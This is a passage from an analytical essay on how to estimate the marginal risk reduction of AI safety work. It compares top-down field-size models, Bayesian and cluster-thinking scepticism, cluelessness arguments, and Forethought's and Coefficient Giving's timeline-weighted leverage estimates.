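The post's own logarithmic model gives 1.2 points per doubling. A commenter asked whether one more person should matter less if the field's "ideal" size were 10 million people instead of 100,000. They would in this model, but the effect of adding one person falls only from about 50 microdooms to 35, because multiplying the ideal size by a hundred adds fewer than seven doublings. The current size matters much more, since replacing the post's 350 people with McAleese's 1,100 cuts the result to 16 microdooms.

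### Jones's spending model

Some top-down models measure effort in money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the risk as a function of total spending. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and his question was what share of national income a society should devote to making AI safe. The risk in his model is

> δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

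where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is how effective the money is. The first term is a floor that no amount of spending can lower. In the baseline case, the risk over the coming decade is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

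With those values, spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years removes about 335 microdooms. The gain from each further doubling rises and then falls. Going from 1% to 2% of GDP removes another 312 microdooms, going from 8% to 16% removes 1,222, and going from 32% to 64% removes only 485, because little removable risk is left. A constant k would be wrong at both ends of this range. With a constant k, enough doublings would also remove more risk than there was to begin with, which the floor in Jones's model prevents.

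Jones finds that the best level of safety spending in the baseline case is 15.8% of GDP. Across most of the values he tries, it is at least 1%, even if future generations are given no weight. These results don't depend on the spending being very effective, because American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which makes even a small reduction in the risk of dying worth a lot of money. In a rougher calculation, Jones supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. This is equivalent to removing 0.7% of the remaining risk per doubling, far below the commenter's 5–10%.

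However, Jones assumes how effective the money is. When he varies his inputs, the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranges from zero to 99%. The case for spending holds up under most of these values in his model, but the model can't narrow the range.

### Measuring difficulty against past projects

The range of difficulty behind k might be easier to defend if it came from history. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attempts this, starting from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that places the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale. Its labels include steam engines, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in theoretical computer science. The post estimates the work behind each:

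- making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years
- landing people on the Moon, including the earlier work on rockets, took 3.3–3.7 million
- P versus NP might take 6,000–60,000, of which mathematicians have done perhaps 3,000–6,000
- AI safety has taken 3,600–27,000 so far, with 10,000 as the central estimate.

The author thinks alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than the Apollo program, and guesses that the field is 10–20% done. If people have put in 10,000 researcher-years so far, solving alignment would take 50,000–100,000 in total.

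These comparisons suggest upper limits to try for the difficulty. The table assumes that the difficulty is equally likely to fall in any doubling between 10,000 researcher-years and the chosen limit, and that success averts a catastrophe in a fifth of worlds.

| Upper limit in researcher-years | Doublings left | k, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 million (Apollo) | 8.5 | 2.4 |
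| 100,000 (field 10% done) | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The first limit is a thousand times the last, yet k changes only fourfold. People who disagree widely about how hard alignment is can still roughly agree on the value of the next doubling, provided they all think alignment is solvable and none claims to know the difficulty precisely.

The evidence for the historical totals is weak. Language models produced the estimates, and ChatGPT tended to give much larger figures for AI safety than Claude, for no reason the author could find. With k at 1 point, the next researcher-year removes 4.0 microdooms if the total so far is 3,600 researcher-years, but only 0.5 if it is 27,000.

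If alignment is like P versus NP, it needs about as many person-years as steam engine safety did, but few people are able to work on it, so a government could not finish it quickly by hiring thousands more. According to the post, people who hold this view tend to think most current safety work will not help to control AI far more capable than humans. If they are right, doubling the whole field would achieve almost nothing unless the newcomers included people who could make the missing discovery. The author disagrees and expects AI safety to resemble air or nuclear safety, where engineers add layer after layer of precautions.

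### Why an estimator might prefer this method

A top-down estimate needs only two inputs, and the estimator can change either one and immediately see the result. It also gives the marginal effect directly, so it avoids Taylor's averaging error.

The more important advantage is that k covers everything the field does. A bottom-up estimator has to add indirect benefits, correct for overlap between agendas and subtract harms in separate steps, and her total omits any effect she hasn't listed. The question "how much safer would the world be with twice as much safety work?" already covers all of this, though someone answering it may still forget some of the effects.

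This estimate may be enough for a funder deciding whether the whole field should grow. If k is plausibly between 0.3 and 3 points, the next worker in a field of 1,100 removes between 4 and 39 microdooms. A funder who would gladly fund a worker who removes only 4 doesn't need to know which agenda will succeed.

### Objections

Nobody has measured k. In some other fields, people can estimate the equivalent number from past progress. Cotton-Barratt gives illustrative figures for medical research. If total investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% of extra investment goes with 0.6 months of healthy life, or about 14 months per doubling. McAleese's counts show the AI safety field growing from 400 workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, almost one and a half doublings, but there is no matching record of how the risk of a future catastrophe changed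 over those years. According to a Future of Life Institute project summary, Cotton-Barratt planned to model safety work with diminishing returns across different scenarios, taking some inputs from existing work and asking experts for others.

The derivation from unknown difficulty doesn't fill this gap, because it calculates k from two other guesses, one about the range of difficulty and one about the share of worlds in which success matters. It is still useful, even to someone who thinks nobody knows the value of k, because it explains why returns might be roughly logarithmic.

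Workers also differ greatly in quality. The commenter on Taylor's model specified quality-adjusted effort, but most calculations omit the adjustment. One of the models in the microdoom post assumes that a tenth of the field does 90% of the useful work. If all the newcomers resemble the other nine-tenths, doubling the headcount would raise useful effort by 11%, which is 0.15 of a doubling, and the next worker would remove 1.5 microdooms instead of 13. No correction is needed if newcomers are as good on average as existing workers, but quality will probably decline somewhat if the field hires the best candidates first.

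The method also gives little guidance on which work to do. The researcher choosing between a monitoring job and a new research group could use k to estimate what an average safety worker achieves in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios. To choose, she would also need to know how each job compares with the average, which she can't learn from a single number for the whole field.

### When AI systems do the research

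Field size is hard to define once AI systems do much of the safety research. The example at the start of this section allowed for difficulties up to 100 million researcher-years, but 1,100 people would need about 90,000 years to do that much. Even a problem the size of Apollo would take them more than 3,000 years. The later doublings can happen soon only if AI systems supply most of the labour. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that sufficiently capable and trustworthy systems could contribute millions of person-years in a few years.

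Suppose they contribute 1 million researcher-years to a field that has accumulated 10,000. That is 6.7 doublings, which would reduce risk by 6.7 percentage points if each doubling still removes 1 point (k = 1). The effect of one more human researcher-year would drop from 1.4 microdooms to 0.014, because the field is then 101 times as large.

That drop would be right if human and AI labour were interchangeable. According to the post, people will probably keep planning, supervision and checking for themselves, and safety work involves a lot of all three. If human checking limits how much AI research anyone can trust, one more competent checker could be worth far more than one more worker is today. Adding human and AI researcher-years together would then badly underrate the human, though leaving out the AI work would make the field seem much smaller than it is.

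It might be better to measure effort by the amount of research that gets checked. If 1,000 checkers can each handle 100 researcher-years of AI work per year, the field produces 100,000 usable researcher-years annually, however much more the AI systems could produce, and each additional checker adds 100. But these numbers are invented, and choosing realistic ones would require judging how research will be done after automation, which would make the estimate partly bottom-up.

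### The identity that links the two methods

Both methods describe the same field, so their answers have to fit together. Imagine doubling the agendas one after another, with a bottom-up estimate of each gain that takes the earlier doublings as given. After the last one, the whole field has doubled, so the gains must add up to k:

> k = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

Here g₁ is the gain from doubling the first agenda, g₂ is the further gain from then doubling the second, and so on. Policy work and other non-research work need their own terms if E includes the people who do it. Suppose there are only two agendas, and doubling either one alone would remove 0.6 points of risk. If they would prevent some of the same catastrophes, doubling the second after the first might remove only 0.4 points, which would make k 1.0 rather than 1.2.

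The same identity holds for individual workers. If newcomers join each agenda in proportion to its current size, the average bottom-up effect per worker, weighted by the number of people on each agenda, must equal k ÷ (E × ln 2).

In the short scenario, the example of the ten extra researchers gave 50 microdooms each, while a k of 1 point gives an average of 13 per worker. Both estimates can be right only if those researchers' agenda is almost four times as effective as the average. Someone who thinks the agenda is typical has to revise one of the estimates, and keeping the bottom-up figure would mean raising k to 3.8 points. With k at 1 point, at most about 290 of the 1,100 workers can be on agendas where one more person removes 50 microdooms, unless additional work on some of the other agendas does harm.

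## The sceptical view: choose between options without numerical estimates of leverage

In the running example, a bottom-up estimate credits each of ten new researchers with 50 microdooms, while the average for the whole field is 13. A funder who accepted both figures would move money to the new researchers' agenda. Sceptics think she shouldn't, for different reasons. Some consider the estimate of 50 too noisy to act on. Others think the evidence doesn't support any single number, or that a community can divide its work sensibly without one.

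### Pulling a noisy estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) is his case against ranking charities by a formula whose inputs are mostly guesses. The argument runs:

1. People already know something about how much good a given kind of action usually does. This knowledge is their prior.
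2. A formula full of guesses has a large error, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.
3. Bayes's rule, the standard way to combine a prior with new evidence, gives more weight to whichever is more precise.
4. So a rough estimate should hardly change anyone's mind, however large it is.

If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, then

> adjusted estimate = (m/Vₘ + x/Vₓ) ÷ (1/Vₘ + 1/Vₓ)

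where m is the prior mean, x is the estimate, Vₘ is the variance of the prior and Vₓ is the variance of the estimate's error. Dario Amodei worked out this result for GiveWell, long before he headed Anthropic.

Suppose the funder's prior for one more safety worker has a mean of 13 microdooms and a standard deviation of 13.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
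| 50 | 13 | 31.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 15.3 |
| 500 | 500 | 13.3 |

The estimate of 500 moves her less than the estimate of 50, because its error is also ten times as large.

This can reverse a decision. The researcher with two job offers estimated 50 microdooms for the monitoring work in a scenario with a 20% chance, and 10 microdooms for the research group in a scenario with an 80% chance. If she uses the same prior for both, and each estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, the 50 shrinks to 15.3 and the 10 rises to 11.1. Weighted by probability, the monitoring work falls from 10 microdooms to 3.1 and the research group rises from 8 to 8.9. But the prior should also depend on the scenario. If she thinks safety work in general does far more good in the 2027 scenario, her prior for that scenario should have a higher mean.

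*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives another reason for a funder to discount the option with the highest estimate in a long list. If thirty agendas were each worth exactly 13 microdooms per worker, and the estimates were unbiased with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate would be about 33 on average. A funder who chose that agenda would get only 13 microdooms per worker, even though nobody had exaggerated.

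Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should adjust estimates in this way. He thought the argument was against calculating expected value badly, not against maximising it. Amodei replied that expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations are usually too hard to do well, so heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable.

Ord also pointed out that the distributions need not be normal, which matters a great deal for leverage. A bottom-up estimate multiplies several guesses, so its error is more naturally a factor (three times too high, say) than a fixed amount. If the prior has a median of 13 and is uncertain by the same factor as the estimate, the adjusted estimate is the geometric mean of 13 and the original estimate. An estimate of 50 then falls to 25 and one of 500 falls to 81, so the larger estimate shrinks by a larger factor but remains higher.

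The choice of prior matters just as much. Another commenter, David Barry, took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. The prior expectation is then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Nobody knows how widely safety projects differ, and GiveWell concedes that people can rarely make the adjustment formally.

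### Cluster thinking

Karnofsky's later essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes cluster thinking as an alternative. In sequence thinking, a person puts every consideration into one model and accepts the result, which is how bottom-up estimates work. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a model, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of the uncertain ones, however large the benefit would be if they were right.

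His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. The sequence thinker halves the vaccination estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it. She discounts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. Even after these heavy discounts, space research wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which it could easily be when the future of civilisation is at stake. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one weak point in favour of space research, and finds several stronger points for vaccination.

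One reason to prefer cluster thinking is that a single missing step can make a chain of reasoning badly wrong. If the bottom-up estimator forgot a condition that has a 1% chance of holding, the estimate of 50 microdooms should be 0.5. Karnofsky expects omissions mostly to make unusual plans look too good. This is less clear in AI safety, since estimators can also leave out ways for a failed agenda to do good. Karnofsky also cites the success of forecasting systems that combine several models and give less weight to outliers.

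He still wants people to build such models, because they expose assumptions and lead to ideas that conventional wisdom would rule out. He says he at first resisted other people's views on the worst global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, and changed his mind when he saw how much work had gone into them. A funder who limits the influence of strange arguments will sometimes be slow to act on a correct one.

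A safety funder who followed GiveWell's approach would rate each agenda on several criteria, of which estimated leverage is only one. She would ask for stronger evidence before making larger grants, favour agendas that several unrelated arguments support, and fund research that makes the estimates less uncertain.

### Ranges of probability

Karnofsky's funder has a single best guess, even if it is an intuitive one. Some philosophers deny that she is entitled to one.

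In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. Simple cluelessness is harmless because the possible good and bad effects cancel. For example, stopping to give a stranger directions may change who is born a century from now, but nobody has any reason to expect the change to be bad rather than good. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Safety research is an example, because it might prevent a takeover, or it might reassure companies into releasing systems they would otherwise have held back.

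Imprecise probabilities are one way to represent this uncertainty. They replace a single probability distribution with a set of them. For example, someone might give a range of 10% to 40% for the chance that AI research is automated by 2027. Taking the middle of that range would defeat the purpose, because the range expresses the judgement that the evidence doesn't favour 25% over 15%.

Anthony DiGiovanni wrote a series of posts in 2025 that extends this to what he calls unawareness, meaning that people know many possible consequences only in vague outline and have not thought of others at all. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that summarises the series, restates the argument in three premises:

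1. To prefer one action for its total consequences for everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all those consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such grounds, and even a best guess would be arbitrary.
3. Everyone's understanding of total consequences is that coarse.

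He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on those grounds.

His worked example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. In DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, the long-term future belongs to rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or "other". Each outcome has a range of possible values, and so does the effect of control research on its probability. In one case, the research makes the rogue outcome 2 percentage points less likely and the others 1, 0.1 and 0.9 points more likely. Multiplying each change by the value of the outcome gives

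> −0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, which is also within the range, the total is −0.0122. In another pair of cases, the total is +0.0005 if the research lowers the chance of the rogue outcome by half a point, and −0.0045 if it raises that chance by half a point, perhaps by making companies complacent.

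A funder who counts only microdooms can ignore the first reversal, which concerns how good the alternative to a takeover would be, but not the second. DiGiovanni's range for the effect on the rogue outcome runs from a 2-point fall to a 1-point rise, so even the sign of the leverage is unsettled.

Under DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Otherwise the two are incomparable. One option can be better even when their ranges overlap. If project A removes between −20 and 50 microdooms, depending on the distribution, and project B always removes 5 more than A, then B is better. DiGiovanni doubts that any two options can be ranked this way once all consequences count, because we are unaware of some of those consequences.

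DiGiovanni calls his numbers wild guesses, and says this is the point. But any range that includes both gains and losses would leave the sign undetermined, so the example can't show that the range should be wide enough to include both. He supports that width with general arguments, for instance that people mostly notice the possibilities that happen to interest them. He also quotes the opposite view from Greaves and William MacAskill, who think that on every distribution in any reasonable set, work against AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, leverage is imprecise but still positive.

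It is also unclear when a comparison is too coarse to rely on. People trust their best guesses about jobs and marriages without knowing all the consequences, and *The Train to Arbitraryland* raises the question of where to draw the line between such cases and those that call for suspending judgment. According to DiGiovanni, a person should suspend judgment when her comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A funder could accept this test and still think that the case for some safety projects does not depend on such choices.

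A funder who accepts the whole argument would choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion. If she thinks she may set aside the effects she is clueless about, DiGiovanni says she should arguably favour causes that do good in the near term. If she accepts ranges but thinks they are narrower than his, she could reject only the projects that do worse under every distribution and choose among the rest in some other way.

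### Spreading the work over scenarios

Ord's essay for Forethought offers a less radical way to choose between options without estimating leverage. He assumes that nobody can know exactly when transformative AI will arrive. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. The field can prepare for several dates at once, even though one person can't. He guesses that someone whose best project takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. So individuals should mostly do what suits them, while funders and career advisers monitor the overall mix.

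Slow projects can also grow. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe had to explain the idea of AI governance to Ord, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

Funders can decide how to divide work between early and late scenarios without numerical estimates. Early scenarios deserve extra attention because few people will have had time to work on them, and because today's companies and techniques are a better guide to them. It is also easier to switch from urgent work to slow work than the other way round. Later scenarios deserve attention because junior people will have gained influence by then, because some work has to be done in sequence, and because a later American government may be more open to regulation. Staff at AI companies are well placed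 to work on early scenarios and school students on late ones, even if they agree about timelines.

But some of these considerations favour different scenarios depending on the level of risk. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 2% risk. The early scenario then contributes 4 of the 5.6 percentage points of total risk, which favours working on it. Now suppose the risk is 99% in the early scenario and 80% in the late one. If effort reduces risk most when the odds are close to even, as on an S-shaped logistic curve, the same effort removes 16 times as much risk in the late scenario. The funder needs at least a rough idea of the risk to know which scenario the consideration favours.

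Ord thinks governments and academics should hedge more against early AI by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that AI safety professionals have already gone beyond hedging and are betting on early AI, but he isn't sure because the whole portfolio of work is hard to see. Others reply that early scenarios offer enough extra leverage to justify the emphasis.

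### Does every allocation imply a number?

Anyone who says that a portfolio leans too far towards early scenarios must have some idea of how far would be right. A possible reply to all the sceptics is that funders have to allocate their money somehow, and every allocation implies relative weights, so it would be better to state them openly.

To test the reply, imagine a funder who gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2035 an 80% chance, and spends $6 million on the early scenario and $4 million on the late one. If she is maximising expected value and wouldn't move a dollar, the last dollar must do equal good on both sides:

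> 0.20 × L₂₀₂₇ = 0.80 × L₂₀₃₅

Here L is the marginal leverage of a dollar, which must be four times as high in the 2027 scenario. The ratio would still be four if she had split the money 90/10, so it comes entirely from her credences.

If returns are logarithmic, the split does imply how the risk reduction per doubling of spending, k, compares between the two scenarios. Marginal leverage is then proportional to k divided by total spending, so if no one else is spending, k must be 4 × 6/4 = 6 times as high for 2027. If other funders already spend $90 million on the early scenario and $10 million on the late one, the totals are $96 million and $14 million, and k must be about 27 times as high. If she ran out of good proposals for late work, her split shows only that leverage in 2027 is at most four times as high.

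So an observer can infer little about leverage from a portfolio without also knowing the funder's credences, the shape of returns, what others spend and which proposals she turned down. The inference may still be useful to the funder herself. If she works out that her grants make sense only if k is 27 times as high for 2027, and finds this absurd, she should move some money.

The reply has some force against Karnofsky and Ord, who both accept expected value as a goal, but not against someone who holds ranges of probabilities. As DiGiovanni argues, being forced to choose doesn't give her an impartial reason for the choice. Suppose her credence in the 2027 scenario is anywhere from 10% to 40%, and she thinks leverage is between two and eight times as high in that scenario as in the later one. The last dollar spent on the 2027 scenario then does between 0.2 and 5.3 times as much good as the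 last dollar spent on the later one. She may settle on a 60/40 split because of the staff she has, without believing the ratio that an observer would calculate from it.

Her behaviour can show whether she thinks the last dollars spent on each kind of work are exactly equal in value or incomparable. Suppose a donor offers to add 1% to whatever she spends on late work. This would give her a reason to shift some money to late work if she thought the values were equal, but a 1% bonus is far too small to matter if she thinks they are incomparable.

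Critics object that such a person can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose she has a 60/40 plan with a $1,000 bonus and swaps it for a 40/60 plan, since she has no preference between them. She then swaps that for the 60/40 plan without the bonus, for the same reason. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second trade. The objection works only if earlier choices should not affect later ones, a principle DiGiovanni finds much less plausible than his own first premise.

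## Do the methods agree on which scenarios offer most leverage?

Nobody has published a full estimate of leverage for each date, but two sources give part of one. Forethought estimated the value of preventing an AI takeover in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios from separate factors. *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post in the newsletter of Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder, assigned a rough leverage multiplier to each of several periods. A top-down calculation based on the field's growth can provide a check on both.

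The methods mostly agree that a researcher who can start now has more leverage to prevent a takeover in the 2027 scenario, though this depends on how much she adds to the field's growth. They don't clearly show where money has more leverage, and they disagree about work that would improve the future in other ways.

### Forethought's figures for all three dates

Mia and Will are Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, who filled in Forethought's chain of probabilities. The 2022 career model is by a different Taylor. As before, each figure is conditional on the rows above it.

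| | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
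| Product as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Mia's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Forethought's claim that the future is worth 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one should therefore be 62–75%. Mia and Will both still rank the 2035 scenario first. Mia puts 2027 a third higher than 2045, while Will puts them almost equal.

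Mia's reasoning for the first row shows why the middle date does best. She guesses that the United States has an 85%, 55% and 35% chance, at the three dates, of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country. For China she guesses 10%, 30% and 50%. If the United States gains the advantage, the risk that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything is 22%, 10% and 7%, partly because slower progress makes a coup harder. If China does, the risk is about 50% whatever the date. The total risk is then

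- 2027: 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 23.7%
- 2035: 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 20.5%
- 2045: 0.35 × 0.07 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 27.5%

Between 2027 and 2035, the American risk falls by more than the Chinese risk rises. After 2035, the American risk is too small to fall much further.

The second row, mainly war and engineered pandemics, gets slightly worse with time because the world is exposed to them for more years, but it barely affects the result. The third row again peaks in 2035. An early arrival makes people more likely to hastily lock in values that are not quite right, and a late one makes Chinese dominance more likely. Both estimators also count milder concentrations of power in this row, such as control by 100 people.

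Mia and Will reason differently about the last row. Mia worries that if AI arrives late, contagious ideas made with AI will corrupt people's values. Will thinks an open society probably helps the best ideas win, but he also takes seriously an argument he credits to Mia, that only state control of information might protect people from such ideas. That argument would favour a future led by China.

### How much the agreement is worth

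Will's products are between a fifth and a third of Mia's, but both grow by a similar proportion from 2027 to 2035. On Mia's published figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and on Will's it is worth 1.54 times as much. Only this ratio matters for choosing between dates, and the gap between their estimates nearly cancels out of it because Will's stricter view of good values applies at every date.

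Splitting the change from 2027 to 2035 by row shows what the ratio depends on:

| Row | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | +5% | +8% |
| Other catastrophes | −1% | −2% |
| Good enough values | +14% | +22% |
| Reflection and bargaining | +10% | +21% |

Without the last two rows, the ratios would be 1.04 and 1.06, which is close to a tie. Mia called her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and Will felt especially unsure about reflection. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of the future in the early scenario. The first row supports that only weakly, unless the milder concentrations in the third row also count.

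The estimators also agree that the future is worth less in 2045 than in 2035, but for different reasons. The decline in Mia's estimate comes mostly from her figure for reflection and bargaining, which falls by 27%. The decline in Will's comes from his figure for values, which falls by 30%, while his figure for reflection barely changes.

Mia and Will's similar ratios are little better evidence than one careful estimate, because they did not reach them independently. They used the same four factors and discussed the same considerations, and both changed their minds about China during the exercise. They also made the same simplifying assumption, that once the world has passed all four tests, the chance of a near-best future is equal at every date. If that chance were really 20% lower in the 2027 scenario, both ratios would rise by a quarter.

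### The missing half of the estimate

The chain covers only the value of a future without takeover. Forethought gives only a break-even point for the other factor in takeover impact, the reduction in risk. On Mia's numbers, people should focus on the 2027 scenario if they could reduce risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario. On Will's numbers, they would need to reduce it by at least 54% more. For example, someone who could remove 50 microdooms in the 2027 scenario should focus on it if they could remove fewer than 39 in the 2035 scenario on Mia's numbers, or fewer than 32 on Will's.

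Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well pass this test, so it recommends that they focus on the early scenario and that funders focus on dates nearer 2035. For work against takeover as a whole, it thinks leverage is highest if AI research is automated two to ten years from now. These conclusions are based on a list of considerations rather than a calculation, so other methods could be used to check them.

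### A distribution weighted by leverage

*Timelines to what?* focuses on when the most important decisions about AI will be made, rather than when AI reaches some level of ability. The two can differ by years, since people will make some of those decisions after AI research is automated. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of full automation at about 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. But he endorsed a rough estimate that only 15% of "decision importance" falls before 2029.

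The post multiplies each period's share by a leverage factor and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period with the smallest share of important decisions gets the largest share of the weight. The multipliers therefore matter more than the forecast, but little evidence supports them. The author took them from the median answers to a somewhat different question in the funder's 2024 internal survey, and warned that they could be "totally wrong". The author also thought the arguments for larger ratios were about as good as those for smaller ones.

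A lower multiplier would often lead to the same choice. The years before 2029 get more weight than any other period in the table as long as their multiplier is above 1.67. They would need a multiplier of 3.9 to get more than half the total weight.

The post applies the weights to a person deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If she plans for transformative AI at the end of 2033, she can work seven years without the degree or five years with it. These options are equal, because 5 × 1.4 = 7.

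In a simplified version of the post's next steps, her work in each period counts in proportion to that period's weight. With decision importance alone, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree wins narrowly. With the leverage weights, skipping it scores 87 and taking it scores 61. Any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would reverse the decision, so she doesn't need to believe the multiplier is as high as three.

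The author does not advise everyone against such a degree, and suspects the safety field's current division of effort is not far from these weights. A master's is also fairly flexible, because it still helps if AI does not arrive before 2029. Research aimed at late scenarios does worse, because the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

### A check from the growth of the field

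In the top-down formula, the next worker's effect is proportional to k ÷ E, the risk reduction per doubling divided by the size of the field. If k is the same in both scenarios, only the size of the field matters. Forethought expects the community's resources to grow by perhaps 10–25% a year. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, that multiplies them by

- 1.10⁸ = 2.1 at the low end
- 1.25⁸ = 6.0 at the high end.

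One worker therefore removes 2.1 to 6.0 times as much risk in the 2027 scenario. Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much in 2035, so the advantage shrinks to

> 2.1 ÷ 1.54 = 1.4 at the low end, and 6.0 ÷ 1.29 = 4.6 at the high end.

The threefold multiplier lies inside this range, but so do 1.5 and 4.5. The comparison is also slightly biased against the later period, because 2035 is near the end of the 2029–2036 period that the multiplier covers. The middle of that period is only about five years after the early scenario. Five years of growth would justify a multiplier of 1.6 to 3.1 before any adjustment for the value of the future, so three is near the top of that range.

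According to the forum edition of Forethought's note, the growth rates describe effective altruism rather than the AI safety field itself. Effective altruism is a movement to find the best ways of doing good, and it has supplied much of the field's staff and money. Benjamin Todd estimated that the movement's membership grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. The note puts growth in committed money at 24% a year, excluding money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. But the amounts it cites rise from $10 billion in 2015 to about $29.5 billion in 2021, or about 20% a year.

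The safety field has grown faster than this, by about 40% a year going by counts of 400 workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Eight more years at that rate would multiply the field by 15, to 16,000 people, which is possible if governments and companies do much of the hiring. A worker in 2027 would then have about a tenfold advantage, even after the adjustment for value.

The assumption that k is equal in both scenarios is harder to defend. Forethought expects a lower risk of takeover and more help from governments in 2035, and both reduce how much risk another doubling can remove. If k were 1.5 times as high in 2027 as in 2035, the range would become 2.1 to 6.9. But better ideas and longer projects could make a doubling remove more risk in 2035.

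### Workers who train other workers

The largest problem with the check is that it ignores how workers contribute to the field's growth. A researcher hired now might train several others by 2035, and they might train more. If she and the people she brings in grow in number as fast as the field, they will make up the same share of it in 2035 as she does today. Her advantage in the 2027 scenario then disappears, and after the adjustment for value, she has only 0.65 to 0.78 times as much leverage in 2027 as in 2035.

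Two researchers with the same skills could correctly reach opposite conclusions about which scenario offers them more leverage. The range of 1.4 to 4.6 applies to a researcher who does her own experiments and supervises nobody, while one who founds a successful training programme probably has more leverage in the later scenario.

Another assumption is that effort should be measured by the current number of workers. But if past work keeps its value, each new year of work adds to an accumulated total. The table uses the earlier figures of 10,000 researcher-years so far and 1,100 current workers, assumes growth of 10–25% a year, and allows one more year of work in the 2027 scenario and nine in the 2035 scenario. A number above 1 means the 2027 scenario offers more leverage.

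| Unit of work | Risk reduction, 2027 ÷ 2035 | After adjusting for value |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, by headcount | 2.1–6.0 | 1.4–4.6 |
| One worker who trains others at the field's rate | 1 | 0.65–0.78 |
| One year of work done now, by accumulated total | 2.2–3.5 | 1.5–2.7 |
| One worker hired now who stays, by accumulated total | 0.25–0.38 | 0.16–0.30 |

The last two rows differ because a worker who stays in the field does nine years of work in the later scenario and only one in the earlier. Someone deciding whether to join the field should count all nine. But a person already in the field is usually choosing what to work on this year. If 2027 passes without automation, she can still work on later scenarios for eight years, whatever she chooses now. The relevant figure for her is therefore the effect of a single year of work, which favours 2027.

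### Money

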